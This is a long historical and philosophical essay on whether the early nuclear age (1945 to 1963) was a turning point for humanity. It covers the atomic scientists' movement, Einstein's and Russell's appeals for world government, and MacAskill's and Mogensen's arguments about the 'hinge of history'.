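# The early nuclear age as a claimed turning point for humanity

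## The atomic bomb and the generation that feared it, 1945 to 1963

On 6 and 9 August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. For the next eighteen years or so, many physicists, including some who had built the bombs, told the public that the people then alive would decide whether humanity had a future. Some philosophers and writers agreed. In 1946 Albert Einstein wanted Americans to realise that "mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment," a line that Drueding (2004) puts at the front of *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, her study of the scientists' movement. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and people still disagree about what that implies about the warnings.

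### The weapons

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In a large enough lump of the right material, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb released roughly as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT.

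A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to squeeze and heat a charge of heavy hydrogen until the nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. Designers can make the weapon more powerful by adding fuel. The history *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* puts the increase in power over the atomic bomb at a thousandfold or more. The blast's reach grows only with roughly the cube root of the energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful flattens an area about ten times as wide, or a hundred times as large. That is enough to ruin a whole city rather than just its center.

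Fallout comes from the fragments of split nuclei, most of which are radioactive. If a bomb bursts near the ground, the fireball sucks up earth, the radioactive fragments stick to it, and the wind carries the dust until it falls hours later, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Both bombs dropped on Japan burst high in the air and left much less fallout. The fragments include hundreds of different isotopes, each decaying at its own rate, and nobody in the 1940s could follow them all. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, two physicists on the wartime project, worked out a formula for the average of the whole mixture. The historian Alex Wellerstein still uses it to calculate fallout, as he explains in Lost Women of Science's *Meet the Physicist who Spoke Out Against the Bomb She Helped Create* (2023). As a rule of thumb, the radiation drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase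 sevenfold, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was at one hour.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It leaves cities as exposed as before, and it works only if the other side believes that enough weapons would survive a first strike to hit back and that somebody would give the order.

### From Hiroshima to the test ban

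The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Early in 1950, President Harry Truman announced that America would develop the hydrogen bomb. Wittner recounts in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* that Einstein went on television to warn that "annihilation beckons". American engineers set off the first hydrogen device in the Marshall Islands in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable bomb by 1955. On 1 March 1954, the American test Castle Bravo spread fallout over thousands of square miles.

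In 1957 a Soviet rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The same kind of rocket could carry a nuclear weapon to an American city. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and for some days the two governments were close to war. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

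### The scientists' movement

Some of the bomb's makers had tried to prevent an arms race before the public knew the bomb existed. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out much of the early theory of the atom, met separately with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the weapon before it was used, because a race prepared in secret would be a "perpetual menace to human security". The two leaders rejected the idea that September. In June 1945 a group led by James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory advised against using the bomb without warning. The group argued that the only real secret was that the bomb worked, and that revealing this without an agreement on control would start an arms race.

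Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the full surrender terms and refused them. The petition was dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion in New Mexico, and seventy scientists signed it. It apparently never reached Truman.

After Hiroshima the scientists kept quiet for about two months, at the War Department's request. According to Drueding, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945 ended their silence. It would have given sweeping power over nuclear research to a new commission, which many scientists expected army officers to run. It would also have set prison terms of up to thirty years for passing on secrets with intent to harm the country. Within four weeks researchers from every major laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the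 bomb, had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The federation soon admitted other scientists and became the Federation of American Scientists.

The movement was made up largely of junior scientists. Of the twenty-three delegates at its Washington office that November, only six were thirty-five or older. The senior men already had influence with the government, and several of them found the movement embarrassing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was developed, endorsed the bill and telephoned Los Alamos to calm the bill's opponents there. An older history of the movement describes him as its helpful elder statesman. Drueding doubts this, and the telephone calls are fairly good evidence for her view. Oppenheimer often wanted what the younger scientists wanted but disliked their methods.

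The scientists won the domestic fight in August 1946, when a rival law, the McMahon Act, put atomic energy under civilian control. But they lost the fight over international control, which mattered more to them. Oppenheimer supplied most of the plan, in which a world authority would run everything from uranium mines to power plants. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it at the United Nations. Baruch altered it and insisted that no country should be able to veto enforcement. The Soviet delegate refused, and in the spring of 1948 the negotiators declared a deadlock. The Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members by then, according to its *Our History*. By 1950, money troubles and anti-communist suspicion had more or less shut the movement down.

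### *One World or None*

The movement's main publication took its title from a phrase already in use. Twelve days after Hiroshima, the American weekly The Nation had called for a world government in its editorial *Atom Bomb* (1945), which ended with a choice between "one world or none".

*One World or None* (1946) was Katharine Way's idea. Way, who had signed Szilard's petition, drew up a list of authors and telephoned them, and their promises persuaded the publisher, McGraw-Hill, that the project would work. She edited the book with her friend Dexter Masters, who worked there. It came out on 18 March as a paperback of 79 large pages, priced at one dollar. It sold about 100,000 copies, and Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) records that it was a New York Times bestseller.

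Time's *World War III Preview*, a review from the week the book was published, counted seventeen contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners. Bohr wrote the foreword and the physicist Arthur Compton the introduction. Much of the book teaches basic science. Wigner explained the bomb by comparing it with burning coal, and the astronomer Harlow Shapley described how nuclear energy powers the stars. Oppenheimer mentioned a type of bomb, studied so far only "in a preliminary way", that would be too powerful for any but the very largest targets, such as greater New York. He almost certainly meant the hydrogen bomb, six years before anyone tested one.

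In other chapters, General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the American air forces, estimated that with atomic bombs his B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day, for $200 million worth of bombs. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, examined the possible defences and found none that would stop enough of the attackers. Edward Condon pointed out that an enemy might not need aircraft, since an agent could keep a bomb under the counter of a sweet shop. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that another industrial country could make a bomb in five or six years, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was talking of sixty. Even their estimate was too long, as the Soviet test came about three and a half years after the book. The closing chapters, by Szilard, the columnist Walter Lippmann, Einstein and the federation itself, proposed remedies, most of which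 involved some authority above the nations.

Philip Morrison wrote the opening chapter. He had gone to the Mariana Islands with the team that assembled the Hiroshima bomb, and a month after the attack he visited the city with an army mission. Morrison thought Americans could look at photographs of Hiroshima without taking them in because they didn't know the streets, so he set what he had seen in Manhattan. In his account, which Geographical Imaginations' *Nuclear narcissism* quotes at length, one bomb explodes half a mile above the corner of Third Avenue and East 20th Street. People outdoors all over the city see the flash, and the sound takes a minute to reach the farthest of them. Close to the explosion are old men charred on the side that faced it, men in burning clothes, and children who died on their way home. Brownstone houses have collapsed and rubble blocks the roads. At least 300,000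 people die. Volunteers cremate about 200,000 of them, and the rest remain in the ruins or have turned to vapour and ash.

Morrison extrapolated the scene from Hiroshima, and the number depends on how similar the bomb's effects would be in a crowded district of brick and steel. Three months later the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, also considered what the casualty rates in the two Japanese cities would mean for Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, and called the result "a grim conclusion". Morrison's scene involved a single bomb of the 1945 type, but he warned that a real war would involve hundreds or thousands.

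Reviewers were mostly kind, but Elmer Davis, who had run the government's wartime information office, found the contributors convincing on physics and complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Ivan Oelrich, who introduced a 2007 reissue of the book with the essay *Revisiting One World or None*, points to a different flaw, that none of the contributors foresaw the Cold War. They pictured several wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, rather like Europe before 1914, and expected deterrence to be much less reliable than it later seemed.

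### Einstein's appeal

Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, at Szilard's urging, to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb, but he had no part in building the American one. In May 1946 he became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small body that raised money for the movement and included Szilard, Bethe and the chemist Linus Pauling. That month he sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, warning that atomic power had "changed everything save our modes of thinking and we thus drift toward unparalleled catastrophe". This wording comes from the New York Times report reproduced in Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023). By 25 May the appeal had reached small-town New Zealand, where the Levin Chronicle published it in *Drift Towards Catastrophe* (1946).

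By November the committee was asking for a million dollars to teach the public six statements about atomic energy. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) lists them, including one that any new war would bring atomic bombs into use and that they would "surely destroy our civilization". In a letter to possible donors the following January, Einstein (1947) wrote that "our generation" had released the most revolutionary force since the discovery of fire. These were fundraising appeals, and one might discount them for that reason, though probably not by much. Einstein had already written to the chancellor of the University of Chicago in September 1945, with no money at stake, that nations which kept their full sovereignty would face bigger wars with more advanced weapons.

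In a 1945 essay, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell expected that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would wipe out every large city and leave small farming communities living much as people had in the Dark Ages. Ten years later, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, he and Einstein signed a manifesto warning that war could end the human race.

The war they feared did not come, and this has three main interpretations. The first is that the scientists and philosophers overstated the danger. The second is that the danger was real and people overcame it, which would make the period a turning point that they survived. The third is that the danger was real and has not ended.

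## What would make one generation decisive

Choosing between these readings requires knowing which claim the scientists would have had to be right about. People have meant at least four things by calling a time decisive. A time is dangerous if human extinction is much more likely during it than before or after. It is pivotal if the long-term future depends heavily on what happens then, whether or not anyone alive realises it. People are influential if they can do an unusual amount of good with their money, time or authority. Lock-in occurs if the arrangements people make then last for a very long time and are hard to reverse.

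It's possible to have one of these without the others. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, people who survive this one have only delayed the end, so this century is dangerous but not very pivotal. The seven-day week has lasted for thousands of years, but humanity's prospects would probably be much the same with an eight-day week. People can also live in great danger with no way to reduce it.

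### Parfit, Sagan and Ord

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history," which gave the idea the name it usually has now. He pointed to the speed of change, since science and technology had transformed people's surroundings in two centuries and would soon let people transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few more centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy.

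William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these passages and points out that Parfit simply asserted the claim in print. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, Parfit went further and said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe. He also said that nuclear war probably wasn't one of the ways human history might end soon, and gave a large asteroid as his example instead. So Parfit's hinge doesn't particularly support the scientists of 1945, because it lasts for centuries and their weapon isn't what makes it dangerous.

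The astronomer Carl Sagan did put weapons near the centre of his account. In a 1994 passage, he imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and, almost at once, making "world-altering contrivances". Some civilisations limit what their members may do with these and survive what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish. MacAskill adds two conditions for the idea to guide anyone's choices. The risk has to fall afterwards, because otherwise there is no long future to protect, and people have to be able to do something about it.

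Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher like MacAskill, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that a new age began with the first atomic explosion, when humanity first became a greater threat to itself than nature was. That explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 (Irish Times). Ord's best guess is that the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one. MacAskill puts the risk from an asteroid collision at about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million per century. Ord thinks the dangerous period must be short because humanity can't survive many centuries at 1 in 6, so it will either reduce the risk or be destroyed.

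Ord offers these numbers as guesses, and nobody can check them. If they are roughly right, the atomic scientists lived at the beginning of the dangerous period, before its worst point. The 1 in 100 covers every cause of disaster over a hundred years, so the risk from nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1963 must be smaller.

### Knowledge and access

MacAskill wanted a definition that would help people decide what to do, especially whether to give money away now or invest it and give later. A sum that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore needs a good reason to spend today, and the obvious one would be that today's opportunities are far better than later ones. So he defined the influentialness of a time as the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Expected good is the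 sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

On this definition, influence depends partly on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of finding out. The hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time but was not influential, because someone who can't recognise an opportunity can't put resources into it. Influence also depends on access. Even if the present is the most influential time in history, a farmer in the Central African Republic can't reach the opportunities that make it so. MacAskill therefore attributes influence to a particular person at a particular time.

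What someone does with an opportunity doesn't affect how influential they are. MacAskill's example is a person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to. That person was highly influential, although history went on exactly as it would have anyway.

It is difficult to decide whose probabilities to use. MacAskill says they are our own, but we know about the opportunity, so it's hard to see why the hunter-gatherer's ignorance should count. Andreas Mogensen (2022) raises this problem in *The hinge of history hypothesis* and suggests using the past person's beliefs to work out what they would have done if they had been trying to do the most good, and our own beliefs to judge how good that would have been.

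The Trinity test shows how much can depend on whether we judge an act by the risks people feared or by the actual risks. Before the test, scientists had speculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Irish Times, James Conant, the president of Harvard, immediately thought this had happened when he saw the explosion. Judged by fears like his, cancelling the test might have been the most valuable act in history. But cancelling would have saved nobody from that danger, because the atmosphere was never going to catch fire.

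### Four people in 1946

A war in 1946, years before the hydrogen bomb, could have destroyed many cities but could hardly have killed everyone, so that year wasn't very dangerous in the strict sense. However, governments could perhaps still have prevented the arms race. By the Cuban crisis of October 1962, that chance had gone and the danger was far greater, but a private donor could do almost nothing about it in the few days available. The most dangerous time was therefore 1962, although a donation would have been more likely to help in 1946.

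President Truman is the best candidate for a pivotal person. In August 1945, as The Nation reported, he promised that the three governments holding the secret of the bomb would keep it until they had found a means of control, and in 1946 he chose Baruch to negotiate one. That choice may have mattered for a very long time if a different American offer could have brought the Soviet Union into a system of control, but it mattered little if Stalin would have refused every offer.

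Truman had plenty of influence in either case. He was closer to the person who might have spoken to Hitler than to the hunter-gatherer, because he could have found out about the crisis. Einstein's telegram of May 1946 called it "as yet unperceived by those possessing power to make great decisions" (New York Times report, reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*). But Bohr had already put the case to Roosevelt, and by 1946 the scientists were putting it to anybody who would listen. The large difference from the Hitler example is that nobody in 1946 knew what was coming.

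Szilard understood the danger about as well as anyone but had much less power. His 1939 warning reached Roosevelt. By 1945 he knew more but had lost his access, and his petition that year apparently never reached Truman.

One donor, Henry Haskell (1946) of New York, saw a telegram his brother had received from Einstein, and within days he posted a cheque that he wished "could be a thousand times as large". He and his wife saw no solution short of a federal world government. Einstein was asking for $200,000. If the whole sum would have cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with roughly 2.3 billion people alive it would have saved 2,300 lives in expectation, at less than $90 each, before counting anyone born later. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the true figure was one in a billion, each life would have cost nearly $90,000.

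Haskell could also have invested the money. At 5 percent it would be worth about fifty times as much today, so on MacAskill's measure his dollar had to do about fifty times as much good in 1946 as a dollar can do now, although a nuclear war would probably have wiped out the investment. Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) reported that the committee's members were disappointed with its first year, and that the chemist Harold Urey said the talks on international control had made no progress and would make none. This is some evidence that the odds were poor, though it doesn't prove that Haskell chose badly, since a gamble can be worth taking and still fail.

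It is unclear whether MacAskill's definition covers Haskell's gift. MacAskill counts using one's time to make more people impartial altruists as investment, and the committee was using its money to change how the public thought. Mogensen complains that MacAskill gives no principle for deciding what counts as investment. If changing minds does, most of what the scientists' movement did falls outside the measure, and the movement could have been very valuable without making 1946 an influential year.

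In 1946, the Central African Republic was a French colony called Oubangui-Chari. If diplomats in New York were settling humanity's future that summer, that included the future of the colony's cotton and cassava farmers. These farmers lived at the same possibly pivotal time as Truman, but they had no way to affect what he did.

Lock-in is the hardest of the four to find in 1946. MacAskill discusses a strong form of it, in which a new technology lets the people then alive keep their values in force indefinitely, and his main example is superintelligent AI. The closest proposal in 1946 was a world authority with sole control of atomic energy. Truman and Stalin could have created one but didn't, and Haskell could only pay for pamphlets about it. Whether the arrangements that developed instead are permanent is a separate question.

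### The odds against being special

MacAskill thinks people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live, and his main argument would apply just as well to people alive in 1946. It starts from the rule that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the population. If you live in Scotland and know nothing else, the chance that you are among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

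MacAskill then estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, which allows for ten thousand trillion people even at only a billion per century. There could be far more if their descendants settle other stars. He assumes only a hundred trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is a million divided by a hundred trillion, or 1 in 100 million.

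Evidence can raise a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and statisticians call 100 decisive. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about the future could deserve a factor three million times as large as such a trial's.

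That comparison makes the task sound a bit harder than it is, because the factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough. But the arguments for a hinge of history are far from independent, since they share most of their assumptions and often come from the same people.

People accept extremely improbable things on modest evidence, and they are often right to. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but you believe it when you see the cards dealt face up. If every suit runs in order from two to ace, though, you suspect that nobody shuffled. MacAskill calls an improbable conclusion "fishy" when there is another explanation, not too unlikely itself, for why it seems true. If it seems to you that you live at the most important time in history, the other explanation is that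 you have made a mistake.

He suggests two reasons why people might make this one. They can see the present far more vividly than the past or future, and people who want others to act against extinction have a motive to believe the risk is high. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Li Si was right about the opportunity, since Qin did conquer the other states and its ruler became the first emperor of China, but he went too far in ranking it above every other moment in ten thousand ages.

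Mogensen objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live after us, whereas Parfit's hinge was a time when humanity might not survive. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would also know that humanity wasn't about to go extinct, so preventing extinction wouldn't be urgent.

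The obvious repair is to claim only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, but this changes the mathematics. Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. Mogensen shows that the correct prior is E(1/N), the average of the chances in each possible future, rather than 1/E(N), which is one divided by the average number of people. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, as he does, a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 divided by 7,700, so the prior is at least 1 in 77,000. Raising 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500, which is still large but less than a thousandth of what MacAskill wanted.

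It seems right that MacAskill's tiny prior can't be used against someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility. But the extra probability comes from futures in which everybody dies soon, leaving few later people to compare with. Among futures in which humanity survives and fills the galaxy, the chance of being among the most influential people is as small as MacAskill says. So if the nuclear age was a turning point that people survived, the claim that the generation of 1945 did more for the future than almost all of its trillions of successors ever will must still start from a prior of 1 in 100 million or lower. It is much easier to defend the view that the danger was real and that people overcame it.

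MacAskill also argues that influence has grown as people have learned more, so it will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most threats to humanity. Even in 1970 nobody had worked out that smoke from burning cities might cause a worldwide famine, so Haskell couldn't have known it. Mogensen replies that earlier people can affect everything that later people do, so it would be surprising if they had less influence. The trend appears only because MacAskill's definition leaves out whatever earlier people achieved by investing in their successors.

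MacAskill concedes that this is an unusual period. Everyone lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't continue for long by historical standards. After 10,000 years of growth at just 2 percent a year, there would be 10<sup>19</sup> economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks these facts are good reasons to believe that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years. But both facts were also true in 1946, and neither is a reason to pick one generation over the next twenty.

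### What the scientists claimed

The atomic scientists rarely ranked their own time against all others. In a passage from *One World or None* quoted in Time's *Science* pages, they wrote of "one of the great crises of history" and added, "There is not much time." When Einstein compared atomic energy with the discovery of fire, he was ranking inventions rather than periods of history. He came closest to describing his own time as decisive in his line about mankind's destiny, which is part of a plea for support in the film clip that Open Culture describes.

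They mostly claimed that a catastrophe was coming within years and that people could still prevent it. In the terms used here, the danger lay mainly in the future and the influence in the present. That claim doesn't depend on how many people will live in the next billion years. Haskell only needed to believe that the risk was serious and that the campaign had some chance of reducing it, not that he was among the million most influential people in history.

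They can still be suspected of bias, since they were campaigners assessing something they had built. But events can test a claim about the next few years. In the summer of 1947 Urey predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of atomic bombs in eight years, or sooner with luck, and he believed that war would be inevitable once it could make them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb two years later, and the war he expected did not follow.

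## The argument that the world must unite or perish

Urey expected a war because he accepted an argument that Einstein, Szilard and Russell were making too. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The United States cannot keep the bomb secret, so other states will build it.
2. No defence will stop enough of the bombs.
3. Armed sovereign states sooner or later fight one another.
4. A war with many atomic bombs would destroy civilisation.
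5. Only a few years remain before several states have them.

So the nations must create, within those few years, a world authority with the power to stop them from waging war.

In November 1945 scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched its uranium, argued in a short statement that other nations would have the bomb, that nobody could defend against it, and that the world could not tolerate another war. As Inkstick quotes them, they wanted international control "with teeth in it and placed above the sovereignty of nations".

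The Emergency Committee's six statements covered secrecy and defence as well as the ruin of civilisation. Einstein was the bluntest about sovereignty. In a late 1945 interview, quoted in Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he said, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." Szilard was a little more careful. Common Dreams quotes him as expecting conflicts of interest between the great powers that no world authority existed to settle. He had also helped to write the Franck report, which estimated that other nations would need three or four years to catch up. Urey described the most alarming surprise attack. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) reports him as saying that an enemy could check twenty trunks, each containing a bomb and a time fuse, into the baggage rooms of twenty American railway stations and finish the country as a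 military power. The book was a study by Yale political scientists who were mostly unconvinced by such claims.

The proposal to unite the world was older than the atomic bomb. The Republican politician Wendell Willkie's book *One World* had sold 1.5 million copies within four months in 1943, and students had been founding federalist clubs since 1942. Wittner quotes Einstein as saying that atomic energy had created no new problem and had only made an existing one more urgent. People who already favor a solution tend to see each new problem as a reason to adopt it, so the argument's premises are worth checking one at a time.

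### Russell's essay of August 1945

Russell made the whole argument in a newspaper article that he began writing three days after Hiroshima. Partway through, he noted that he had just learned of the bomb on Nagasaki. The Glasgow paper *Forward* published the article on 18 August.

In a 1945 article titled *The Atomic Bomb* in manuscript, Russell wrote that only America could make the weapon for the moment, but that Russia and the British Empire would soon start work on it. Nations would probably fight for uranium as they had fought for oil. A war with bombs on both sides would, he wrote, end scientific civilisation, though the survivors would at least be unable to make more bombs. The alternative was an international authority with the sole power to make them. It would take over every existing bomb and factory, control all the world's uranium and guard the ore with its own troops. He thought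 nobody could resist such an authority, so wars would cease, apart perhaps from a few brief revolts. People would have to set it up in "the few years during which it will remain open to them".

In the next paragraph he gave up on it: "But I fear all this is Utopian." He thought America and Russia would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other, because neither trusted the other.

His second-best plan was for the United States to use its temporary lead to insist that every other country disarm, or at least every country that refused a close military alliance and the sharing of military secrets. If "one or two wars" proved necessary, they would be short and America would win them. He called the plan less desirable than a voluntary authority but much better than the end of civilised life. However, he expected American respect for international justice to rule it out. That left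 only the hope that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace by itself.

Within about two pages, Russell went from a world united by consent to one united by American threats, and then to one united by whoever won the next war. In a 1947 passage reproduced in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein called world government "certain to come in time", even if the victor of another world war had to impose it, and said the question was how much harm people would allow along the way. Szilard asked whether the world could unite without a third world war. All three men took seriously the possibility that the "one world" in the slogan "One world or none" would come about by conquest.

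### Did Russell want to attack the Soviet Union?

On 1 September 1945, two weeks after the article came out, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. Three years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he gave a talk at Westminster School, and newspapers reported that he had called for war before Russia got the bomb. Russell protested that he had only wanted the West to be ready to use force if the Soviet Union refused international control. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that he had. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that a threat is no use unless you are prepared to carry it out.

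Russell's defenders have a point when they distinguish an ultimatum from a first strike, since nothing in the 1945 article suggests a surprise attack. But someone who recommends a threat of war, knowing that the other side may refuse, is recommending war if it does. The 1945 article describes such a policy, including the wars, and in the 1959 interview Russell comes close to admitting that he supported it. He seems to have favoured coercion at the risk of war for part of the late 1940s, and his flat denials seem to have been wrong.

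His reasoning is easy to follow. If all five premises are true and Stalin will never agree to a world authority, a short war now looks better than a ruinous one later. Once one gives up hope of consent, the case for uniting the world becomes a case for attacking soon. Bernard Brodie, the Yale study's editor, later objected to this kind of reasoning. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes him from 1959, finding it "somewhat bizarre" to choose something so terrible now mainly because we or our heirs would be too stupid to handle the problem later.

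### Secrecy and defence

The scientists were right that the secret would not last. In October 1945 the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) explained in *The Atomic Issue* that scientists everywhere had known the principles for decades and that only a fraction of the procedure was secret. Groves, who predicted that it would last sixty years, was not alone in disagreeing. A vice-president of General Electric thought that no other nation had the wealth and industry to make a bomb. Brodie estimated that another nation would need five to ten years. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, noted that the Franck report had predicted three or four years and that the Russians had taken almost exactly four after Hiroshima. Spies helped the Russians, but Britain also tested a bomb in October 1952, even though the McMahon Act had restricted the exchange of information.

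Niebuhr's point also counts against Einstein's version of the remedy, in which the United States would commit "the secret of the bomb" to a world government. Niebuhr replied in effect that an international commission couldn't keep the secret any better than Washington could. As Russell saw, an authority would have to control materials and factories, but even that would have been harder than he supposed. Brodie and colleagues counted only four places with large known deposits of concentrated uranium, but a determined government could use very poor ore, because uranium is about a thousand times as common as gold and mining is a very small part of a bomb's cost.

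Brodie agreed with the scientists about defence, and illustrated the point with London's most successful day against the German V-1 flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, only four of the 101 missiles that approached England reached the city. Brodie remarked that if those four had carried atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have thought much of the record. An ordinary air defence can succeed by inflicting losses the attacker can't sustain, but a defence against atomic bombs has to stop nearly every one, every day of the war.

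He was less convinced by Urey's example of bombs hidden in trunks. The bomb was a heavy, intricate machine that nobody could fit in a suitcase, and the discovery of a single one would expose the whole plan, so an attacker would do better to use aircraft. Urey's example was poor, but he was right that there would be no adequate defence. Long-range missiles and hydrogen bombs soon made defence even harder, and no country today could stop a full-scale attack by the United States or Russia.

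### How many bombs would it take?

The claim that an atomic war would destroy civilisation depended on numbers that almost nobody outside the American government knew. The best-known sceptic was P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who had worked on military operations during the Second World War. In 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize, he published a book arguing that atomic bombs alone could not decide a war between America and Russia.

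Torrey's *Letter on Blackett's Book* quotes Blackett's central calculation that about 400 improved atomic bombs would have done as much material damage to Germany as the 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs the Allies dropped on it. Each atomic bomb was therefore worth 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs, far less than its explosive energy would suggest, because of the cube-root rule. In Blackett's view, the Allied bombing was not decisive. Russia was much larger than Germany and had more people, so a decisive attack on it would take thousands of atomic bombs.

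Volta Torrey, a journalist who had worked on the American bombing survey that Blackett used, thought Blackett had misread it. The survey had concluded that air power was decisive in Europe once the bombers found the right targets. Ten plants made 80 percent of Germany's aviation fuel. The Allies began to bomb such plants in May 1944, and the German air force's fuel use fell from 195,000 tons that month to 41,000 in November. Torrey also disputed the inference from a country's size to the number of bombs needed to defeat it, arguing that an elephant is much bigger than a mouse but still has only one heart. The New York Times reporter William Laurence had counted targets and arrived at fifty bombs, one for each of forty Soviet cities and ten more for the larger cities and the oilfields.

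Other reviewers were sceptical. Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*, was sure that atomic bombing would be far more effective than the bombing of the Second World War. The Spectator (1948) asked what Blackett meant by a decisive weapon, since probably no weapon had ever beaten an equal opponent unaided. But Philip Morrison, whose chapter on Manhattan had frightened so many readers, accepted that even a thousand bombs would not settle a major war by themselves.

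Torrey seems right that 400 bombs on well-chosen targets would have crippled Germany. But Blackett was probably closer to the truth about the late 1940s, because in mid-1948 the United States had only about fifty bombs, and some would have missed or never arrived. Russell's second-best plan, a war to disarm the Soviet Union, would very likely have led to a long conflict, with Soviet armies moving into western Europe, rather than the brief one he had counted on.

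But a country can be wrecked long before it is defeated. Germany fought on for years while its cities burned, and a state that could absorb hundreds of atomic bombs without surrendering would suffer more than one that gave up after ten. Blackett's argument shows that in 1948 the weapons to ruin a whole continent in a few days didn't yet exist, but it does little to show that people would come through an atomic war well. The hydrogen bomb soon changed the first point, because it flattens about a hundred times the area. By Blackett's own arithmetic, a few tens of hydrogen bombs could replace his thousands of atomic bombs. The scientists' description therefore fits a war in 1960 better than the war they expected around 1950.

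### The missing possibility

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that sovereign states will inevitably go to war. The evidence was that great powers had fought each other repeatedly, and two world wars in thirty years had made it natural to expect a third. Russell told BBC listeners in March 1947 that war was certain to recur while the world had no central government, according to the newspaper report *Britain Would Be Battleground in Atom Warfare*. But the governments that started the earlier wars generally thought they might gain something by winning. Those wars are a much poorer guide to what a government will do if it expects to lose its own cities whoever wins.

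In *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter in the published Yale study, which appeared in 1946, the same year as *One World or None*, Brodie complained that advocates of world government argued on an "or else" basis and never asked whether it was feasible. He then responded to Oppenheimer's remark that the atomic bomb was a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie argued that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation, since a state that destroyed its enemy's cities a day before losing its own would gain very little by striking first.

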